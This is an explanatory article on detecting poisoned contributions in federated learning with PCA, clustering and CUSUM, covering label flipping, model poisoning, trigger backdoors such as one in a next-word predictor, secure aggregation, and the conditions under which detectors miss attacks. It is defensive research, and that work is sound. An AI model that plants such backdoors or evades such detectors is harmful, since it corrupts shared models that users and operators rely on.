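# Detecting poisoned contributions in federated and on-device training with PCA, clustering and CUSUM

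## Federated training and how it is poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for phones and tablets, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private or too large to collect. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of federated learning including next-word and emoji prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and the credit rating of small enterprises at WeBank.

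Federated training improves privacy because the server cannot inspect the training data, but this also lets anyone who controls a device, or only the data on it, corrupt the shared model. Detecting these poisoned contributions means looking for the statistical traces they leave. Three long-established tools can do this. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which a set of vectors varies, which exposes vectors that stand out. Clustering groups similar vectors. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up weak evidence over time until the total crosses a threshold.

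### One round of federated averaging

A client is a device or organisation that trains the shared model on its own data; it may be a phone, but also a hospital or a bank. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters, a vector w. Client k runs a number of steps of gradient descent (small parameter changes, each meant to reduce the model's error) on its own examples, arrives at parameters w_k, and returns its update, Δ_k = w_k − w. The server then moves the model by the weighted average of the updates:

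w_new = w + Σ_k (n_k / n) Δ_k

Here n_k is the number of examples on client k, and n is the total across the clients in the round. This rule is called federated averaging. McMahan and colleagues wrote it as an average of the returned models rather than the updates, which is equivalent because the weights sum to one.

Take a model with two parameters, currently w = (1.0, 2.0), and three clients with equal amounts of data.

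| Client | Parameters after local training | Update |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 1.9) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| B | (1.3, 1.8) | (0.3, −0.2) |
| C | (1.1, 1.7) | (0.1, −0.3) |

The average update is (0.2, −0.2) and the new model is (1.2, 1.8). Suppose an attacker controls client C and sends (−2.9, 2.7) instead of the honest update. The average becomes (−0.8, 0.8) and the model moves to (0.2, 2.8), in the opposite direction from all three honest updates. Replacing one of m equally weighted updates shifts the average by one m-th of the change in that update. Here, C's update changed by (−3.0, 3.0), so the average changed by (−1.0, 1.0). An attacker who can guess the sum s of the other updates can therefore make the average equal a chosen vector v by sending m·v − s.

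Plain averaging neither limits nor checks what C sends. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) showed that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine client, a participant that may send anything. In the three-client intrusion-detection system of *BRFID* (2026), a server running federated averaging treats the one poisoned update the same way as the two honest ones.

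Larger federations make the crude version of the attack harder. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a realistic phone deployment as having ten million clients or more, of which the server picks perhaps 100 to 1,000 per round. A lone attacker who wants to control the average must then multiply the intended change by a factor in the hundreds, and an update that large is easy to notice. Attackers can also do damage without controlling the whole average. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points out that a small number of faulty machines can significantly reduce performance even when they send only moderate values, which are hard to detect.

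### Kinds of poisoning

Attacks differ in where the attacker intervenes and what the attacker wants. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training examples or labels but leaves the training software unchanged. The standard example is label flipping. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had malicious clients relabel pictures of airplanes as birds. This takes no expertise, since the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model's architecture or the other clients' data.

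In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself or the training that produces it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for attackers who control a device completely and can set its learning rate, its loss function and the update it submits. In sign flipping, which is about the simplest case, the attacker trains honestly and then multiplies the update by a negative number. With a factor of −10, C's honest update of (0.1, −0.3) becomes (−1.0, 3.0). Many attacks combine model poisoning with data poisoning by training on corrupted data and then scaling up the resulting update.

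An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse at everything, for example by sign flipping or submitting random noise. A targeted attack produces particular errors on ordinary inputs and leaves general accuracy alone. The airplane-to-bird attack, for instance, makes the final model mistake unaltered airplanes for birds. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, includes an image classifier that assigns any picture with a fixed white patch to the attacker's class, and a next-word predictor that completes "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". Bagdasaryan and colleagues also planted backdoors triggered by natural features, and give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

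Sun and colleagues, among others, use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably, but reserving "backdoor" for attacks that use a trigger is more useful for judging detectors. The server can detect an untargeted attack by measuring the model's overall accuracy, and flipped labels by measuring accuracy for each class. Neither measurement reveals a backdoor unless the test data happen to contain the trigger, which the server does not know.

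### Why only the update arrives

In federated training, a client's data stay on the device, and the server receives a vector of parameter changes. Corrupted examples can affect the shared model only by changing that vector, so *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, classes data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. A detector that examines updates can in principle catch both. Methods that clean the training set are common where one organisation holds all the data, but in federated training they would have to run on the device.

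A model poisoner can submit any vector, whereas a data poisoner can submit only what the genuine training software produces from some set of examples. The survey conjectures that model poisoning is provably the stronger attack but identifies no formal proof. An experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues supports the conjecture. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, making the backdoor work half the time took 8 compromised participants with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning. Data poisoning is not necessarily easier to detect, since its updates come from the same software as everyone else's. It may also be more widespread, because the survey notes that an attacker may be able to reach the data of far more clients than the software.

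### Malicious, corrupted and merely unusual clients

An odd update can come from a malicious client or from an honest one whose data somebody else has corrupted. Tolpegin and colleagues mention that malicious clients can be devices that the attacker adds to the system, devices that the attacker has broken into, or devices whose owners take a bribe. A phone with the correct software and a well-meaning owner can also return a poisoned update if it trains on doctored pictures that its owner saved from the web. The server should leave both kinds of update out of the average, but it should then treat the clients differently, because the honest one becomes useful again once someone cleans its data.

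The third client is honest, and its data are sound but unlike other people's. Its update should be included in the average, because learning from such data is a major reason to train on many devices.

How common this client is depends on how the data are spread. If someone dealt all the training examples out to the clients at random, each client's data would be a fair sample of the whole and honest updates would differ only by sampling noise. The literature calls such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Real clients hold non-identical (non-IID) data, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* sorts the differences into several kinds:

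- The mix of labels differs. Kangaroos appear in photos from Australia or from zoos, and some emoji belong to one demographic.
- The inputs differ, as when people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths.
- The same label covers different things. Parked cars in winter are under snow only in some places.
- The same input has different correct labels, because people prefer different next words or hear different sentiment in a sentence.
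- The amount of data differs.

*FL-CLEANER* (2025) adds differences in data quality, and the survey gives the example of a client whose low-resolution camera supplies images to a model designed for sharper ones.

These differences make detection hard because they affect the update in the same way as poisoning does. The fourth kind is the clearest case, since a client whose owner really does use a label differently from everyone else trains on what is, numerically, a label-flipped data set. If this honest client and an attacker return the same vector, say (−0.6, 0.5) in the example above, any rule that uses only that vector and the other clients' updates must flag both or neither. Separating them requires further information, such as the client's behaviour over many rounds or a look at the data on the device. The problem hardly arises when clients have nearly identical data, because honest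 updates are then close together and a stray one is suspicious.

Experimental results therefore depend heavily on how much the data differ between clients. Researchers commonly simulate these differences by splitting a standard data set unevenly by label, with shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A large value of the distribution's parameter α gives every client a similar mix of classes, while a small value gives each client mostly a few classes. *PoCQ* (2026) tests defences on medical images of nine classes with α = 0.5. It calls this skew moderate and says that, in this regime, a rule based on the size of updates is at real risk of mistaking skew for poisoning. Such splits vary the labels and perhaps the amount of data per client. *FL-CLEANER* observes that differences in features and quality are hard to simulate unless the data set comes already divided by person, so most studies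 leave them out. A low false-alarm rate on a label split is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on real users' phones.

### Excluding a contribution or limiting its influence

Detection judges whether a particular contribution is poisoned, so that the server can drop it. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule whose result no single update can move very far, without judging individual updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a set bound to that bound before averaging.

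Applied to the example with client C poisoned, the rules give the following.

| Server's rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Plain average, had C been honest | (0.20, −0.20) |
| Plain average, C poisoned | (−0.80, 0.80) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.20, −0.10) |
| Clipping to length 0.5, then averaging | (0.04, 0.01) |
| Excluding C, then averaging | (0.25, −0.15) |

With three clients, trimming one value at each end leaves the median. The median and exclusion both recover roughly the right direction. Clipping prevents the damage, but the model makes almost no progress in that round.

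Clipping can work better than that when there are few attackers. Sun and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round and one attacker in every round. In most rounds, 90 per cent of the honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of general accuracy, while a bound of 5 did not stop it. Choosing the right bound required knowing how long honest updates are, and a detector needs the same information.

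Robust aggregation does not require the server to decide which clients are malicious, but a median discounts an honest client's unusual update as readily as an attacker's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues cite evidence that median rules greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when data differ between clients. Robust aggregation also leaves the attacker in place for the next round. Both robust aggregation and detection usually need the individual updates, which the server cannot see under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum.

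### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 updates, of which 50 are poisoned, and flags 59.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned updates | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest updates | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The detection rate is the share of poisoned contributions that the detector flags, which in this table is 40/50, or 80 per cent. Some authors call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of honest contributions that the detector flags, here 19/950, or 2 per cent. The two rates should be read together, because a detector that flags every update has a detection rate of 100 per cent. The share of alarms that are false is a separate measure, here 19/59, or about 32 per cent, and it depends on how rare attackers are.

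A false-positive rate averaged over all honest clients can hide large differences between them. If 50 of the 950 honest updates come from clients with unusual data, and 15 of the 19 false alarms fall on those 50, the detector wrongly flags 30 per cent of them and less than half a per cent of the other honest updates. Its published false-positive rate is still 2 per cent.

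## What can be measured when updates are visible and when they are summed

A detector can test only what reaches it, so the first design decision is where to put it. There are four usual places.

| Where the detector sits | What it can examine | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Server, single updates visible | Each client's update in each round | The data behind the update |
| Server, sums only | One total per round, or one per group of clients | Who contributed what |
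| After aggregation | The combined model's behaviour on test data | Who changed it |
| On the device | Raw examples and labels | Whatever an attacker who controls the device conceals |

Most of the literature on PCA and clustering assumes that the server sees each client's update. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a server can infer clients' data from the updates, so operators of large systems have been moving to designs where the server sees only the sum. Screening raw examples on the device avoids the privacy problem, but it works only if the attacker has not taken over the software.

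### How secure aggregation hides an update

*DisAgg* (2026) briefly describes SecAgg, the standard protocol, which dates from 2017. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret key, and both expand it into the same mask, a random-looking vector the same length as the update. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. When the server adds up everything it receives, the masks cancel and only the sum of the updates remains.

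In the earlier example, the first parameters of the three honest updates are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, or 2, 3 and 1 in tenths. Arithmetic is modulo 100. The masks are 37 for the pair A and B, 85 for A and C, and 54 for B and C.

| Client | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +37, +85 | 24 |
| B | 3 | −37, +54 | 20 |
| C | 1 | −85, −54 | 62 |

The numbers sent add up to 106, which wraps round to 6, the correct total. The server cannot learn anything about A's true value from the message 24 alone, because every possible true value has a mask that would produce 24.

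Phones lose their connections, and if C disappears after A and B have applied their masks, the leftover masks spoil the sum. Each client therefore splits its secret key into shares beforehand and distributes them among the others, so that if enough clients survive, they can help the server remove C's masks. But if C was only slow, the server could then unmask C's update when it arrived. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) prevents this with a second, private mask. The survivors give the server shares for removing either C's pairwise masks or its private mask, and honest clients never reveal both kinds for the same client. Because every pair needs a mask, the server's work grows with the square of the number of clients. A later version, SecAgg+, pairs each client with only a few neighbours, and *DisAgg* gives its complexity as on the order of N log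 N for N clients.

Per-client PCA and clustering fail on masked vectors because their lengths, angles and distances reflect the random masks. Masking also protects attackers. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that a client can submit any erroneous parameters behind a mask.

### How a sum dilutes one client's shift

Suppose honest updates vary independently along some direction with standard deviation 1, and an attacker shifts one client's update by 5. The sum of m updates has standard deviation √m, but the shift in the sum is still 5, which is 5/√m standard deviations. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a detector with a threshold of 3 standard deviations raises an alarm, assuming normally distributed noise. The detector's false-positive rate is about 0.13 per cent in every row.

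| Clients in the sum | Standard deviation of the sum | Shift, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 31% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 8% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

Taking the average instead of the sum changes nothing, since it shrinks the shift and the noise alike.

Summing dilutes the signal most when a single attacker makes a moderate change. If ten of the 100 clients shift their updates in the same direction, the total shift is 50 and the sum again stands out by 5 standard deviations. An attacker who multiplies an update a hundredfold to control the average is also visible in the sum, although the server still can't identify the client responsible.

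In practice, an attack is harder to detect in the sum than the table indicates. The server must compare each round's single total with totals from earlier rounds, but honest updates change as training proceeds. Variation shared by all clients grows in proportion to m rather than √m. If each honest update has a shared round-to-round variation with standard deviation 0.2, this contributes 20 to the standard deviation of a sum of 100 clients, twice as much as their independent noise. The attacker's shift of 5 is then only about 0.2 standard deviations of the sum. If the attacker contributes every round, CUSUM can add up these small shifts.

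### Sums over small or overlapping groups

The server can recover some of the signal by running secure aggregation separately in smaller groups. With 100 clients in ten groups of ten, one group's sum stands out by 1.6 standard deviations instead of 0.5. The signal is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so doubling it requires groups a quarter the size. Comparing sums from the same round also cancels out movement common to all clients. However, smaller groups provide less privacy, because each client's update is combined with only nine others instead of 99. If the server excludes a suspicious group, it also loses up to nine honest contributions.

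Overlapping groups can help the server identify individual suspect clients. Group testing finds a few infected people with fewer tests than people by pooling samples and working out from the pattern of positive pools who is probably infected. *FedGT* applies this method to 15 clients in eight groups of four, so most clients belong to more than one group. For each group, the server computes the first principal component of the aggregated model's last layer and the model's accuracy on 100 validation examples. It clusters the groups on these two numbers, treats the cluster with the highest accuracy as clean and all other groups as contaminated, and then calculates which clients, if malicious, would best explain the pattern.

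When groups overlap, the server can combine their sums to isolate fewer clients than any one group contains. If it knows the sum of A, B and C and also the sum of A and B, it can subtract to get C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose groups for which no combination of the sums isolates fewer than four clients, so clients have the same privacy as in secure aggregation among four. The testing round uses about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation, and they ran it only once during training.

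Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the malicious clients relabelled horses as deer. When five of the 15 clients were malicious, the final models compared as follows.

| Defence | Horses classified as deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| Geometric median of the updates | 25.2% | 79.7% |
| *FedGT*, stricter rule | 5.3% | 76.5% |
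| *FedGT*, flagging only the estimated number of attackers | 18.6% | 79.5% |
| Perfect knowledge of the attackers | 3.7% | 80.5% |

The stricter rule nearly eliminated the attack, but it also excluded honest clients, which made the model less accurate overall than it was with no defence. In a simulation of the decoding step where one group test in twenty gave the wrong answer, the number of misjudged clients rose quickly with the number of attackers. The reported error values imply that almost none of the 15 clients were misjudged with one attacker, about two with three attackers, and four or five with five attackers.

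All clients in the CIFAR-10 test had similar data, and 9.2 per cent of group tests were wrong. The error rate was 19.5 per cent on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion images that the experimenters split partly by imaging system. With five attackers, the stricter rule reduced balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) from 60.3 to 54.9 per cent. Group testing also requires attackers to be few, because it can't clear any client when every group contains an attacker. The method suits a consortium of hospitals better than a fleet of phones.

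### Letting clients test the combined model

Masks hide the individual updates, but a backdoor has to work in the combined model, so another approach is to test that model's behaviour. The clients have plenty of suitable test data, though the server may have little. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten clients per round check the new model on their own examples. Each client measures how the error rate for every class changed between successive accepted models, and votes against the new model if the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones. If five or more clients vote against it, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

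The clients missed no attacks and wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of honest rounds when they had a history of 20 model changes and the CIFAR-10 model had already stabilised. The server alone, using its own small test set, wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent. These are percentages of rounds, so they aren't comparable with the share of clients that a per-client detector flags. The evidence for perfect detection is weak, since each setting involved at most 15 attacks, and a detector that misses one attack in ten would catch all 15 about one time in five.

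Detection depended heavily on the length of the history. On a set of handwritten characters, the method missed every attack with a history of ten changes and caught them all with 20. On CIFAR-10, with a history of 30, it missed between 20 and 60 per cent of attacks when the clients voted without the server. An operator would have to find the right length without knowing what the attack looks like.

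Sending the model history adds about 200 MB per selected client for a 10 MB model, or roughly 20 MB with compression. Malicious clients can also vote, and Andreina and colleagues estimate that the method can tolerate at most three attackers among ten voters if about half of the honest voters misjudge a poisoned model. The method never identifies the malicious client, which may therefore take part in the next round. Because it uses per-class errors, the method suits backdoors that disturb an ordinary class as a side effect. Voters would miss a trigger that leaves every class's ordinary errors unchanged.

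### Proofs, encrypted computation and enclaves

Secure aggregation can also require each client to give a zero-knowledge proof that its update has a certain property, which reveals nothing else about the update. A range proof shows that every parameter change lies between two limits, and a norm proof shows that the update's overall length is below a bound. For large models, the norm proof is a much tighter limit. If a million parameters may each change by up to 0.01, the update can have a length of 10, whereas most honest updates in the handwriting experiment described earlier were shorter than 2. Apple's 2024 workshop on privacy-preserving machine learning included a talk on PINE (Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement), a method for proving a norm bound.

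A norm proof enforces clipping on clients that would otherwise skip it, but its usefulness depends on the bound chosen. It does not stop a poisoned update of normal length.

Proofs can also protect clients from the server. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2023) have the server prove that it ran the agreed detector correctly. Their detector works on visible updates, so the method doesn't address the conflict with secure aggregation.

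The detector itself can run on encrypted data. Xhemrishi and colleagues describe an earlier protocol in which clients hold secret shares of one another's updates. The server obtains only the distance between each pair of updates and keeps the updates that lie close to others. Pairwise distances are enough for many clustering methods, and even for PCA, because they determine the arrangement of the points up to rotation and reflection. For the same reason, they disclose more than a sum does, though Xhemrishi and colleagues consider it unclear how much. There are 4,950 distances for 100 clients and 499,500 for 1,000. Andreina and colleagues say that the private version of FLguard, another encrypted defence, requires considerable and burdensome changes to the training process.

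A trusted execution environment, or enclave, avoids most of this computation. It is a part of a processor and its memory that the machine's operator can't read, and the hardware can certify which program is running inside. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design in which devices encrypt their uploads, and a key service inside an enclave releases the decryption keys only to programs that the devices have approved. A poisoning detector could be one of those programs. It could read every update unencrypted and undiluted, and drop the suspicious ones before the total left the enclave. Reporting the flagged clients to the operator would compromise their privacy, because the fact that somebody's update is unusual is itself private information.

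The hardware is the weak point. Eichner and colleagues do not claim that their first version withstands physical attacks, processor vulnerabilities or side channels (clues such as timing and memory-access patterns).

### What Google and Apple run

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google uses secure aggregation in production to train language models for its Gboard keyboard, and that the method handles models with millions of parameters and thousands of clients per round. In a sum of 2,000 clients' updates, the single client's shift of 5 would equal 0.11 standard deviations of the sum.

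Google also trains Gboard models with differential privacy, a guarantee that the released model would be nearly the same without any one device's data. The usual method clips each update and adds random noise to the total. Daly and colleagues count more than thirty Gboard language models with guarantees between ε = 0.994 and ε = 13.69, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The guarantee also limits detection. Ignoring a tiny correction, a test of the released model can raise an alarm at most e^ε times as often with a given client as without it. At ε = 0.994 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no such test could detect a lone poisoner more than 2.7 per cent of the time. At ε = 13.69 the limit is too loose to matter. The guarantee also restricts the damage a lone poisoner can do, but only if the updates are actually clipped. Under secure aggregation the device does the clipping, and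 an attacker who controls the device can skip it.

Google's newer systems use enclaves, so far mainly for statistics rather than model training. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes one in Gboard. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) describes an added layer of encryption that keeps individual contributions hidden even inside the enclave, because researchers regularly find new side channels. Google plans to use this design in Android's SafetyCore service to measure how well its safety classifiers work. If training moved to the same design, a detector inside the enclave would again have only sums.

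Apple has published less about its production system. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, by Smiroldo, Litton and colleagues, describes training an app-selection model on users' devices, which send only updates to a central server for aggregation with privacy guarantees. According to Eichner and colleagues, Apple encrypts uploads with keys that last for one round and combines them in memory with differential privacy, but has not opened the device or server code to inspection. Software that combines decrypted updates in memory could in principle first compute each update's length or its similarity to others. Apple's researchers are also working on stricter arrangements. *PREAMBLE*, by Rothblum and Talwar, studies a system in which two servers together compute a sum of gradients. A per-client detector on either server would have no more access to individual updates than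 it would under SecAgg.

These designs mostly guard against a prying operator. Eichner and colleagues list potential adversaries from data scientists to data-centre staff, and include other users only to require that nobody's privacy depend on those users' behaviour. Daly and colleagues do acknowledge that verifying the work done on clients can be difficult.

### Choosing features

When single updates or small-group sums are available, the detector needs a number or a short vector to test. Three simple features are an update's length (its norm), its distance from a reference update, and its cosine similarity to the reference, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The table applies them to client C from the earlier example, with the average of A and B as the reference.

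| C's update | Length | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (0.1, −0.3) | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Sign flipped: (−0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | −0.76 | 0.57 |
| Multiplied by ten: (1.0, −3.0) | 3.16 | 0.76 | 2.95 |

Detectors often measure both length and direction, because the sign flip doesn't change an update's length and the scaling doesn't change its direction. Han and colleagues use cosine similarity as a first check and distance from the previous global model as a second. They compute cosine similarity between whole models rather than updates, which can hide an attack because one round changes a model only slightly. In the example, the starting model is (1.0, 2.0). C's honest model has a cosine similarity of 0.994 to it, and the model with the flipped update has 0.996, so the poisoned model appears slightly safer than the honest one.

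Distance detects both attacks in this two-parameter example but loses power as the number of parameters grows. Suppose an update has d parameters, each with a standard deviation of 1 around the reference among honest updates, and the attacker adds a shift of 5 in one direction. The shift increases the squared distance by 25 on average, while the standard deviation of the squared distance among honest updates is √(2d). For a million parameters that is about 1,414, so the attack raises the squared distance by less than 0.02 standard deviations, even though the server can see the whole update.

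One remedy is to use only the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into class labels and is where flipped labels act most directly. For targeted attacks, *FedGT* uses only the last-layer weights for the class under attack. With 512 such weights, the same shift of 5, if it falls entirely within them, stands out by about 0.8 standard deviations. But the server must first work out which class is under attack, for example by watching the accuracy for each class, and an attacker can leave the last layer alone and plant the behaviour in earlier ones. Using the whole update covers the earlier layers too, but it works only if the detector can find the few directions in which the poisoned updates differ. Measured along the right direction alone, the shift is again 5 standard deviations.

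## Finding outlying updates with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the clients' updates differ most, so the server doesn't need to know in advance which parameters an attacker will change. It describes each update by a few coordinates along those directions. An update can then look suspicious because its coordinates are extreme or because they capture little of the update.

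### Computing the components

The server stacks n updates of p parameters as the rows of a matrix X. It subtracts the average update μ from every row, since otherwise the first component would mostly show the direction the updates share. It may also divide each column by its standard deviation. This stops a layer with large changes from dominating the result, but it also magnifies parameters that hardly change, where the differences between clients are mostly noise.

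Singular value decomposition factors the centred matrix X_c:

X_c = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V, the principal components, are orthogonal unit vectors. The first, v₁, points in the direction of greatest variance, v₂ in the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and the variance along v_j is s_j² / (n − 1).

For a model with a million parameters, the covariance matrix has 10¹² entries. With 100 clients, the server can instead use the 100 × 100 matrix X_c X_cᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between centred updates. Its eigenvectors are the columns of U and its eigenvalues are the s_j². Client i's coordinate on component j is s_j u_ij, so the server can find every client's coordinates without computing the component itself. To score other updates later, the server can compute the component as v_j = X_cᵀ u_j / s_j.

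The server must also choose k, the number of components to keep. One common rule is to keep enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90 per cent, and another is to look for a sharp drop in the singular values. If k is too small, ordinary differences between honest clients remain in the residual and can hide an attack, but if k is too large, the components absorb the attack as well. After centring, n updates have at most n − 1 components with any variance, and keeping them all would make every residual zero. Tolpegin and colleagues keep two components so that they can plot the result. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) recommends 20 to 100 for convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier.

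### Distance along a component and distance from all of them

For an update x, the coordinate along the top component is

t = v₁ᵀ(x − μ)

and the first score is its absolute value, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. With several components, the server can add up the squared coordinates after dividing each by the variance along its component. The second score is the norm of the residual,

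r = ‖(x − μ) − V_k V_kᵀ(x − μ)‖

where V_k contains the k components kept.

Suppose a model has three parameters, PCA keeps a single component b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the updates are not centred. The honest update (3.0, 4.1, 0.1) has the coordinate 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.08 along b. Its projection onto b is 5.08 b = (3.048, 4.064, 0), which leaves a residual of (−0.048, 0.036, 0.1), with length about 0.12.

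| Update | Coordinate along b | Residual norm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: (3.0, 4.1, 0.1) | 5.08 | 0.12 |
| Third parameter altered: (3.0, 4.1, 1.5) | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| Reversed: (−3, −4, 0) | −5.00 | 0 |
| Honest, multiplied by ten: (30, 41, 1) | 50.8 | 1.17 |

The altered third parameter shows up in the residual but not in the coordinate. The reversed update has no residual, so a detector that uses only the residual would rate it as more normal than the honest one. Its coordinate has the opposite sign to the honest value of about 5, but a detector that compares only absolute values would miss this, because 5.00 and 5.08 are nearly equal. Centring on typical honest updates solves this, because the reversed update then lies about 10 from the centre.

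The updates that the server uses to compute the components also affect which score catches an attack. If they include the poisoned updates, a strong attack pulls a component towards its own direction, so the poisoned updates have extreme coordinates on that component and small residuals. If the components come from clean earlier rounds, an attack in a new direction appears in the residual.

### Label flips in the output weights

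Tolpegin and colleagues proposed using PCA to find clients that flip labels. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs at random among 50 clients and trained for 200 rounds with five clients in each. They did the same with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Malicious clients relabelled one class, the source class, as another. Damage was the fall in source-class recall, for example in the share of real dogs that the model recognises as dogs. The table gives the loss in percentage points for two of the six flips, averaged over ten runs.

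| Malicious clients | Dogs relabelled as cats | Trousers relabelled as dresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 |

With 40 per cent of clients malicious, the model no longer classified any dogs correctly, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent. In a separate comparison, the classes not involved in the flip changed by at most 0.34 points in total.

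The model recovered when the malicious clients stopped after round 75, so excluding attackers can repair much of the damage even after many poisoned rounds. When they instead began at round 75, final recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST if the last round included a malicious client than if it did not.

The detector uses only the last-layer parameters that produce the suspected class's score. For every client in rounds 10 to 200, it records how these parameters differ from the global model's. It then standardises all the differences together, computes two principal components and plots the results. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the procedure for all ten classes. In every published plot, with between 2 and 20 per cent of clients malicious, the poisoned updates form a visibly separate group.

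The plots are encouraging, but they contain far more data than a server has when it judges an update. Five clients over 190 rounds supply about 950 points, of which roughly 19 are poisoned when one client in 50 is malicious, while a single round supplies only five points. Tolpegin and colleagues recommend running the analysis before each aggregation, but they show only the pooled result. Their algorithm ends with the plot and has no rule for deciding which points are malicious, so the experiment gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. Honest updates are also unusually alike in this experiment because the clients' data are identically distributed.

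They report that the groups stay separate even though honest updates change over 190 rounds of training. Their formula may explain part of this. As written, it subtracts the new global model, the average of the models returned in that round, which removes any movement the five clients share. A detector that pools raw updates from many rounds would not have this protection.

### When the top component points at the attack

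PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, and nothing guarantees that this is the direction of the attack. Suppose a share ε of the updates carry the same shift of length δ and otherwise vary like the honest ones. The shift adds

ε(1 − ε)δ²

to the variance along its own direction. Suppose also that honest updates have a variance of 9 along their main direction and 1 along the attack's, at right angles to it. The top component points at the attack only if the added variance exceeds 8.

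| Malicious clients out of 50 | Shift needed, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 7.1 |

Even if a lone attacker were 19 standard deviations from everyone else, the top component would still reflect ordinary differences between clients, although any of these shifts would be obvious along the right direction. Keeping k components helps because the attack's direction then only has to rank among the top k by variance. Non-identical data make detection harder by increasing the variance among honest clients, which the attack has to exceed.

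Chance adds a second obstacle when there are many parameters and few clients, because pure noise then also has a leading direction. If every parameter has independent noise of variance 1, random matrix theory gives the approximate condition for the top component to tilt towards the attack at all:

ε(1 − ε)δ² > √(p/n)

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the shift must exceed 33 standard deviations if PCA uses a million parameters, but only 5 if it uses the 512 output weights of a single class. This strongly favors using only the output weights to detect label flips, provided that most of the shift falls on them. Real updates vary mainly in fewer directions than they have parameters, so the condition shows roughly how p and n affect detection but doesn't predict where a particular detector will fail.

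Spectral outlier removal uses the top principal component to filter updates. The best-known version in federated learning is divide-and-conquer, which Tripathi and colleagues credit to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. The server picks a random subset of the parameters to keep the calculation manageable, centres the updates, computes the top component and scores each update by its squared coordinate along it. It removes the updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. It can also repeat this with new random subsets and keep only the updates that are never removed.

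If the principal component aligns with the attack direction, the scores separate well as long as attackers are a minority. Let δ be the distance between the honest and malicious groups' means. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, the overall average lies 0.2δ from the honest mean and 0.8δ from the malicious one, so the squared scores are 0.04δ² and 0.64δ² before noise. At 50 per cent, they are equal. Using a random subset of the parameters saves memory, but it doesn't make a shift spread over all of them easier to find, because it discards signal along with noise.

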